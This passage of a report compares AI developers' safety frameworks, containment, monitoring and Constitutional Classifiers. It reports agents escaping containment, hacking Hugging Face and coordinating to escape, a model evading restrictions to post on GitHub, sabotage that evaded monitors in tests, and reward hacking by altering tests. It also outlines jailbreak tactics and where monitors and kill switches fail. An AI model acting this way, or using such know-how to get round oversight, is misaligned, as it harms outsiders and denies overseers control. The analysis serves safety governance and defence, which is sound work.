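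OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for the most severe risks, staff identify how a model could cause severe harm and choose safeguards for each route. For each safeguard, they also choose a way to measure its effectiveness and an "efficacy threshold" that it should meet. The framework does not include the thresholds or explain how they should rise with a model's capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on this version, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. The criticism seems fair, since the framework explains how OpenAI will decide but does not state how many successful attacks it would tolerate.

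### Required arguments

Anthropic replaced its lists with required arguments in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. In version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety whenever a model reaches one of four thresholds. What they have to argue depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | What the developer should argue |
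|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
| The model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | The same holds for well-funded teams with trained scientists |
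| People rely heavily on AI models that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage | The models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
| The model can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams | Even state-backed users and the company's own staff will not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

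Anthropic suggests what each argument will probably need, such as evidence that jailbreaks are difficult to sustain, but a developer could make its case in another way. When sabotage is barely plausible, for instance, the developer might rely mainly on showing that its models lack the abilities sabotage requires. At the highest threshold, the developer also has to consider that AI may have produced much of the safety evidence and could have manipulated it.

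Anthropic made the change because nobody can yet give detailed instructions in advance for testing models far more capable than today's or making them safe. A developer who makes an argument can rely on safeguards invented after the policy was written, and must also explain how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion, which a checklist doesn't require.

The company acknowledges that the main weakness of this approach is that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would like third parties to decide whether each argument is adequate, but until they do, each developer judges its own. Breaches are also harder to detect than under a list of required mitigations, because a weak argument can look thorough, whereas a missing filter is obvious.

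The arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following them regardless of what its competitors do. For its own models, it has kept part of the old list. It promises to maintain or improve its level 3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons, including input and output filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers. This is probably the most sensible way to combine the approaches, because the minimum prevents a persuasive argument from justifying very weak safeguards, and the argument can address dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the list.

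### Google's fixed levels and open process

Google recommends a security level for each Critical Capability Level in a table, but chooses safety mitigations through an open-ended process. The security levels take their numbers from a scale by RAND, an American research organisation, which ranks security by the strength of the attackers it should withstand. Google defines level 2+ as RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing.

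| Critical Capability Level | Recommended security level | Google's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be capable of stealing it |
| Cyberattack | 2+ | Defenders can automate their work, and society can adapt |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | The harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
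| Substantial acceleration of AI development | 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models |
| Full automation of the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could reach far greater capabilities in a short time |

Level 2+ can include background checks, teams dedicated to insider threats and simulated attacks by skilled adversaries. Level 3 may add measures to stop anyone from getting access alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights further.

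Google bases its choice of level 2+ for biological weapons on the thieves it considers likely. This reasoning is not entirely convincing, because a state-backed thief could publish the weights, making them available to groups that could not have stolen them. Google itself describes a leak of such a model as potentially highly damaging.

Google has no equivalent table for safety mitigations. It develops safeguards for the capability in question, tests them and estimates the residual risk. An internal governance body then decides whether that risk is acceptable before release. If the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, this body must also review a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use. Google may later revise the safeguards in response to incidents. It can also accept weaker ones if past data suggest that few people attempt the misuse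 in question.

Google explains that safety mitigations need adjusting more often than security mitigations and vary more with the capability. This is reasonable, because the weights need protection against theft whatever product uses them, while a good defence against jailbreaks depends on the product, its users and the latest attacks. But it leaves outsiders without a standard for judging Google's filters, although they have one for judging its security.

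The security table is also flexible. Its levels are recommendations to the field, and they refer to RAND's goals and principles instead of its specific measures. Google may accept lower security for one of its models if it judges that level adequate, for example because other developers have no better security for similar models.

### Which stage each tier binds

Developers also have to decide when a tier's requirements take effect. They could apply them at release, when outsiders first get access, or while the model is still being trained.

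OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework, which has numbered tiers, and its Preparedness Framework together describe its practices. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its two capability levels are High, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for models that create an unprecedented kind of danger. These levels resemble the second and third tiers of the Frontier Governance Framework.

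OpenAI generally must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Google's misuse tiers require safety mitigations only for external deployment.

| Tier | Further development | Internal use | External release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Security mitigations | Security mitigations | Security mitigations and safeguards against misuse |
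| OpenAI High, cyber | Security mitigations | Also safeguards against a misaligned model, if use is large-scale | Also safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI Critical, all categories | Halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard of safeguards and security, then meet it | Same standard | Same standard |
| Google, misuse tiers | Security mitigations | Security mitigations | Security and safety mitigations |
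| Google, AI research tiers | Security mitigations | Also safety mitigations, if use is high-risk | Security and safety mitigations |

OpenAI has good reason to start its cyber tier earlier than its biological one. A model that knows a lot about pathogens poses little danger to the company training it, but one that is good at hacking might get around the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it. OpenAI would then lose some of its ability to control other risks.

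Google judges that background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model. It treats danger from the model itself separately, periodically assessing the risk of misalignment, including in high-risk internal use, once a model can understand its situation and get around basic oversight. None of Google's tiers requires safety mitigations before development can continue, although it applies some during training as a general practice.

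The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a strong argument for requiring mitigations before external release. OpenAI's agents did the damage during an evaluation, when a rule that covered only external release would not yet have applied.

### Astra and the Critical tier

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be in force. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it would revise the framework. Two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* still linked to version 2. Its *Safety* page listed no new version among the posts from 7 October to 9 November.

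Version 2 of OpenAI's framework did not specify the safeguards a Critical model would need. If a model reached that tier, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI had no Critical model at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. The Critical level for cybersecurity covers essentially the same abilities as Tier 3 of OpenAI's other framework, such as exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

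Further tests were more conclusive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. In a separate test, it started with an ordinary user account and gained full control of the operating system. On 1 September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical.

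OpenAI decided that its safeguards had to cover both a criminal using Astra for an attack and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Astra could take such actions during development, so safeguards introduced only at release would not be enough.

During development, OpenAI isolated Astra's work more strictly from the internet and from other internal systems. It monitored the model's tool use and planned to pause suspicious activity if staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company encrypted saved copies of the model and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

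For the release on 3 September, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, applied stricter limits to high-risk accounts and extended its monitoring to customers' use of tools. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions.

It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. It paused some training for two weeks, but to secure its systems after the Hugging Face attack. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra as Critical. Read strictly, "halt further development" would have required OpenAI to stop the smaller runs as well. OpenAI could answer that Astra was not yet officially Critical and that the new requirements were in place before the large run resumed. But it set those requirements within weeks and described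 them in blog posts, without first adding a Critical standard to the framework. Leaving the requirements for the top tier undefined is dangerous because the company then has to write them when it has the strongest reasons to continue development.

The evidence on the safeguards also shows why the level of assurance matters. Refusal training and monitoring would both count as done on a fixed list of mitigations, even though tests found gaps in each. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1 in 12 requests still got past this layer, although there were other layers behind it. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade oversight, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its framework sets no numerical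 threshold that outsiders could use to check that conclusion.

OpenAI has since argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, 28 September). Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI regards that as a long-term aim because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The rule would apply during training, well before the framework generally requires safeguards for a High model.

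## Mitigations during training and internal use

A developer can lower a model's risk before outsiders use it by removing dangerous material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, and isolating and monitoring it during training. The risk rises again when employees start using the model for everyday work, because it then has access to the company's code, messages and computers.

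### Filtering the training data

A model trained without text about dangerous pathogens should be less useful to someone who wants to make such a pathogen. This protection remains even if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several small language models from scratch, with and without filtering. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The filter had up to two steps:

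1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.
2. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, scored the remaining documents. The researchers removed those that scored above a set limit.

The classifier added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The strictest version of the filter left out the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist flagged, about 8% of those in the main training phase.

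The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that overlaps with weapons work, but did not test whether the models could help make a weapon. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their knowledge of other subjects.

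Filtering was also hard to undo. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing topics, and the models still resisted learning it. Safeguards that developers add after training typically fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled the safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison, so a customer who adapted such a model for office work might remove its protection by accident. Still, each attack on the filtered models took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a determined group could continue for much longer.

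The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. The filtered models did well on 1,000 new questions when each came with a research abstract containing the answer. An agent with a search tool could therefore find what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could find the same page without the model. That is true of a single fact, but a capable model might also combine and explain hundreds of papers, which few novices could do alone.

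The researchers got better results by adding circuit breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes harmful topics. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking mostly failed to use the supplied abstracts. But no combination of protections withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also gave it the abstracts. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, which brought no clear benefit over filtering.

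It is uncertain how well these results apply to frontier models, which are far larger and might infer some of the missing facts from general science. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing cyber offence, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as securing it. In biology, too, filtering removes knowledge that legitimate researchers could use. For models that run on a developer's own servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive material in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users.

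By 2025, several frontier developers had said that they filtered their training data. None of them had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result, so outsiders could not judge how much the filtering lowered the residual risk.

### Teaching the model to refuse

Safety post-training changes how a model uses the knowledge that remains after filtering. In the simplest form, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, then rewards it for refusing new harmful requests. The model may learn a crude rule, such as refusing any question that contains the word "virus". It would then refuse a nurse who asks how the flu virus spreads on a ward, but answer a harmful question that avoids the word.

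Developers also train models to reason about written rules. The rules might distinguish preventing an infection from making a virus more contagious. The developer rewards the model for working out which rule applies before it answers, which should help with requests that don't resemble any of the training examples. This training also gives monitors some reasoning to read, and a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI evaluates how easy each model is to monitor, both during training and before release.

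However, a model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that found fine-tuning usually adds only a "wrapper" around a model's capabilities. An attacker can get past this wrapper with a jailbreak or, if the weights are available, remove it with further training.

Training can also reward the wrong behaviour. If a coding exercise only checks whether a program passes certain tests, a model can score well by altering the tests, which is known as reward hacking. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs call for AI agents to find and repair faulty exercises, and for staff to track whether a model changes its behaviour when it recognises that it is being tested.

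Good behaviour may also fade during long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. Training on remembering instructions helped one model stay within its limits for longer.

These problems are the reason OpenAI does not rely on a model's good behaviour while it is still training it.

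### Containing a model during training

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. OpenAI uses several layers of protection throughout, so that one can limit the damage if another fails, but relies on different layers at each stage. "Alignment" here means training a model to behave as its developer intends.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
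|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for real work outside that environment | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of suspicious use |

Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards.

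日本時事新聞 reports three reasons OpenAI gives for strict controls during research. First, the model has not yet completed the safety training and checks that OpenAI requires before release. Second, researchers sometimes use larger set-ups than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Finally, a training run involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

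Isolation lowers the risk that a model will reach anything it could damage. OpenAI uses three nested barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model's programs may do, a virtual machine separates those programs from the underlying computer, and a boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. The company tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

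Monitoring is meant to catch a model that gets past other safeguards. In the system OpenAI described in August, classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they detect something suspicious, more powerful AI systems examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.

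Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, although the share varies widely. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* calls this "a substantial compute tax". A company short of chips would have a strong incentive to monitor less.

Finally, staff need to be able to stop a run. OpenAI has built a central system called the Control Room, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in an experiment. If the Control Room fails, frontier research models also stop.

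### The pauses of August and September 2026

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company introduced many of these controls after the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents running with reduced safeguards also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI suspended frontier research that let models run code or use tools with possible internet access. It restored some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. The two-week training pause applied to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. When the company disclosed the pause on 18 August, it was still holding back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Another reason for caution was that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber tier.

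The company also expanded its monitoring. It had focused on internal deployment and its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored some other uses of tools. The new rules covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of tools for Astra.

Outsiders had little way to check any of this. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that some people online doubted the company's explanation and suggested that a laboratory could blame safety when a training run was going badly. It also notes that investors were disappointed by OpenAI's growth at the time. Their disappointment could count in OpenAI's favour, since a delay risked making it worse, but it would also have made a respectable excuse more useful. The scale of the engineering work makes it unlikely that the pause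 was only for show, though evidence that outsiders could inspect would be more convincing.

A second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise sent questions to a chatbot outside the company, although it should have had no internet access. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed. The company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

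The incident shows why stopping agents quickly matters as much as detecting problems quickly. If 10,000 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 9 million actions in two and a half hours, but only 35,000 in the 35 seconds that the Control Room allows.

### Guidelines for training runs

During the second pause, OpenAI issued its proposal for safety documentation before each frontier training run, with a set of early guidelines that it expects to revise. 卜 reports the main steps:

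1. The training team documents why the run is safe, covering the model's alignment, its isolation and the monitoring.
2. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the chief scientist, the head of safety, and a head or vice president of research, and each of them can veto the run.
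4. During the run, training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The company must also keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training, tests and internal deployment. After a serious incident, researchers remove or repeat parts of the training to investigate how the behaviour arose, and OpenAI publishes the conclusions. The senior leader in charge of a run is responsible for its safety case, and this counts in the leader's performance review.

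The dissenting report is probably the most useful of these steps, because it assigns someone to find mistakes that the training team would prefer not to find. The individual vetoes also help, because they in effect let the most cautious reviewer decide. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and vetoing a run that the company's plans depend on takes courage. The guidelines give auditors and internal oversight bodies access to the documents, which should at least make a careless approval easier to detect later.

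### Why internal deployment needs its own decision

A model can do much more damage when employees use it for everyday work than it could in a sandbox, even if it behaved well there for months. OpenAI calls the start of internal use a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. Its employees use models that can reach Slack, the company's source code and its internal infrastructure. Isolation can no longer be the main safeguard, because the model needs this access to be useful.

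Before allowing internal use, OpenAI tests the model for specific failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. It also replays records of past work with its coding agent, Codex, to see how the new model behaves in realistic situations. OpenAI applies the same filters against cyber and biological misuse to internal use as it does to public use. Employees who use Codex must generally turn on a tool that flags risky actions and sends them back for review. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models do at this stage and watches especially for signs that a model is sending confidential data elsewhere.

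These practices go further than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which generally requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. The difference matters because a company can change a practice more easily than a published commitment.

Google requires safety mitigations for internal use only when the use is high-risk and falls in its AI research tiers. Anthropic instead recommends making its argument against sabotage once people rely heavily on models with sensitive access, which can happen without any release.

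Suppose a developer's own security team wants to use a new model to check code. OpenAI would review the model before employees used it this way. Google's approach would depend on the model's tier and how risky Google judged the work to be. Under its policy, Anthropic would consider how much the team relied on the model and whether the model could plausibly carry out sabotage.

Anthropic's condition matches the risk most closely, because a model poses much risk only when it is both capable and has broad access. But people come to rely on a tool gradually, so it may be hard to say when the condition first applies. OpenAI's review has a clear starting point, which makes it easier to check whether the company skipped it. A good policy would probably use both, with a review before first use and another whenever the model gains important new access.

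### Whether criteria at release come too late

Many rules focus on public release, when a model reaches the most people. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models.

The July break-in is the clearest example. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that tracks whether OpenAI follows the terms of its restructuring, lists some of the decisions OpenAI employees had to make. They had to choose how to test an unreleased model of unknown capability and whether to supervise it. When they discovered that models were coordinating to escape, they had to decide how to respond and how soon to resume. A rule about releases would not have governed any of these choices. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta models also hacked real systems during cybersecurity tests.

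Another reason to decide earlier is that if a company uses a model to write its security software or train the next model, an unnoticed fault could weaken the safeguards that later decisions depend on.

The counterargument is that a model poses little risk to the public while only a few employees use it, because the company knows who they are, can monitor the model and can switch it off. Using the model internally may also make its release safer by revealing problems that tests miss.

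OpenAI's experience with a model that can work alone for very long periods supports this. The company used it to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and gave some employees access under monitoring. The model then behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. In one evaluation, staff told it to share its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on the software site GitHub. The model spent an hour getting around its restrictions to post them there.

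OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and improved the model's training. It also added a monitor that looks at a whole sequence of actions, because each step can seem harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as a source of evidence alongside fixed tests, and acknowledges that each method has shortcomings.

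The reply works well for misuse, because a hundred known employees are much less likely to include a terrorist than millions of anonymous users. It is weaker when the model itself causes the harm, because the danger depends on what the model can do and reach, and hardly at all on the number of users. Some of the harm in July fell on outsiders, although OpenAI had not released the model. The reply also depends on someone watching the model and being able to stop it in time. It therefore supports a less strict criterion for early internal use, but one that at least requires monitoring and a working way to stop the model.

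*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers wait a fixed number of days before using a new model internally. A developer would register a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The period would start at ten days and might later rise to 90. Developers could continue training in the meantime, because banning this would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow one version to be used early.

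A fixed delay is easy to verify, and it would stop managers from shortening the tests when engineers want the new model. But it would also slow useful work, including safety research, and ten days may be too short to find problems that only appear in long tasks. It would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during a safety test, so developers would still have to isolate and monitor the model throughout the waiting period.

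## Mitigations at release and afterwards

A developer knows who its users are during internal use but loses that advantage when it releases the model to the public. Some of the new users will keep rewording a harmful request until they get an answer. If the model runs on the developer's own servers (a hosted model), the developer can put several layers of protection between these users and the model's dangerous abilities.

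### The layers around a hosted model

Someone who wants a hosted model's help with a weapon may have to get past five layers:

1. The model refuses, because the developer has trained it to.
2. Classifiers screen the request and the answer, and can block either one.
3. Account checks pick out people who keep triggering the classifiers, so that the developer can restrict or close their accounts.
4. The developer reserves the riskiest functions for users whose identity and work it has checked.
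5. The developer widens access gradually, so that a problem its tests missed may appear while there are still few users.

Developers can relax one of these layers if another is stronger. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, says in its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that a more reliable model may need fewer restrictions on who can use it.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much the first two layers contribute. They took a sample of prompts that red-teamers had written to attack one of Anthropic's models and tested it on versions with different protections. Only about 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training, partly because the red-teamers had disguised their questions so heavily that the answers were often harmless. Refusal training reduced this to 14%. Adding an input classifier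 reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Refusal training probably works better against casual users, since these red-teamers were trying to get around refusals.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models that the company has fine-tuned to recognise dangerous content. They take their name from a "constitution", a written list of what users may and may not get help with. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic turns the list into a classifier in five steps:

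1. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category on the list.
2. Other models translate and paraphrase these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has read descriptions of existing jailbreaks invents new ones.
4. Researchers add harmless requests, which they collect from contractors, to show the classifier what ordinary use looks like.
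5. They fine-tune one classifier to screen inputs and another to screen outputs.

If a new danger appears, staff can add it to the list and generate new examples. Without the permitted categories, the classifiers would block too many harmless requests.

The output classifier works while the model is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate exceeds a set limit. In training, the classifier therefore pays a penalty at every position in the text:

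total penalty = Σ error(y, pₜ) + λ × language error

Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. The last term, with weight λ, keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text.

Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon. In a simple model based on their most successful red-teamer, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers offer this only as an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent, although a trick that works on one question may well work on the next.

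### From the first trials to the present system

The January 2025 paper reported on two versions of the classifiers, and neither achieved all of the results.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 183 active red-teamers, for more than 3,000 hours by the researchers' estimate | 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts |
| Result | No jailbreak produced detailed answers to all ten test questions | 4.4% of prompts succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers |
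| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computing cost | High | 23.7% |

The prototype was robust, but it rejected almost half of all traffic, which made it unusable. The later version was practical, but people had not yet tried to break it.

Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public trial in February 2025 in which 339 participants spent around 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days. Four participants then got the model to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The trial was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. But a popular model faces far more potential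 attackers, for much longer.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified weaknesses in the old design and introduced its successor. Attackers could break a harmful request into innocent-looking fragments, or have the model disguise its answer so that it seemed harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the question. The new system therefore evaluates each answer together with the request.

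This increased the compute needed for screening by about 50%, so the researchers added a linear probe as a first check. The probe is a simple formula that calculates a score from the guarded model's internal activity, and it needs almost no extra compute because the model has already done most of the computation. It scores every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

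The finished system costs 3.5% as much to run as the researchers' version of the old design. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a month-long trial that ended on 1 January 2026. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. They had found 13 such weaknesses in the old design in 695,000 attempts, which is equivalent to about four in 198,000. The improvement is probably real, although the difference between four and one could be partly luck. Outside experts also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort, which is a better reason for caution.

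Even a successful jailbreak may make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions without a jailbreak, but 49% and 32% when Cunningham and colleagues applied two different jailbreaks. The difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could look for techniques that reduce performance less.

Anthropic now uses classifiers to guard much more capable models. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after governments, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic reported that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

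### What the ASL-3 protections contain

Classifiers are one part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the set of protections that Anthropic first applied, as a precaution, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes six measures against misuse:

| Measure | What it does |
|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Block dangerous requests and answers, at first only on biological weapons |
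| Offline monitoring | Uses stronger systems to look through past conversations for jailbreaks that got past the classifiers |
| Bug bounty | Pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks |
| Threat intelligence | Employs specialist firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks |
| Rapid response | Retrains the classifiers against a new jailbreak within days or weeks |
| Access controls | Exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking |

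Rapid response makes the other measures more useful. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it uses a language model to generate many variations and trains a classifier to block them. According to Anthropic, this works best against attacks similar to the original. It still limits how long a jailbreak remains useful. Making a biological weapon takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, so an attacker whose jailbreak fails after a week may not make much progress.

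ASL-3 also includes more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights has to give a reason and get a second person's approval. Company computers run only approved software. Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, giving staff time to notice.

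These controls are not meant to stop state hackers who target Anthropic specifically, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to extend the ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons.

### Monitoring and the events that reopen a decision

A developer judges a model acceptable on the evidence it has before release, and use may prove it wrong. Measure 3.5 of the EU Code therefore requires monitoring for as long as the model is on the market. Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods, which draw on several kinds of evidence:

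- Users, affected groups and bug hunters can report problems, anonymously if they prefer.
- Staff can look for traces of the model in known malware, software repositories, public forums and social media.
- Logs can reveal patterns of misuse, provided that the developer protects users' privacy.
- The developer can check reasoning that it hides from users, which nobody outside the company can do.

Each of these methods can detect misuse that the others miss. A criminal who is getting good results will not file a report, but may leave traces in logs or malware. Logs are less useful when an attacker spreads a project over many accounts, or when the developer deletes the logs quickly for privacy reasons.

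The developer must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators can then find out whether a new technique has made the underlying model more dangerous, even if the filters still hide this from the public.

The Code sets deadlines for developers to report serious incidents involving their models to the EU's AI Office. A developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then investigate the cause, including how any safeguards failed.

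Before release, the developer has to write down the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. It could specify, for example, that the case fails if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that the company cannot block within a week. Samwald and colleagues give further reasons to reopen the assessment:

- The model has gained abilities, for instance through new tools or more computing power per answer.
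- People have started using it in a substantially different way.
- There has been a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one.
- Better tests have shown that the earlier ones were unreliable.

An incident at one company can therefore give another a reason to reassess. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, any developer with similar agents could reasonably have asked whether its own safeguards would have stopped them. A developer planning a change that would undermine its earlier case must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

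The developer itself usually judges whether the evidence has "materially undermined" its case, and it loses revenue if it then has to restrict or withdraw the model.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced such a decision on Anthropic. The company had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

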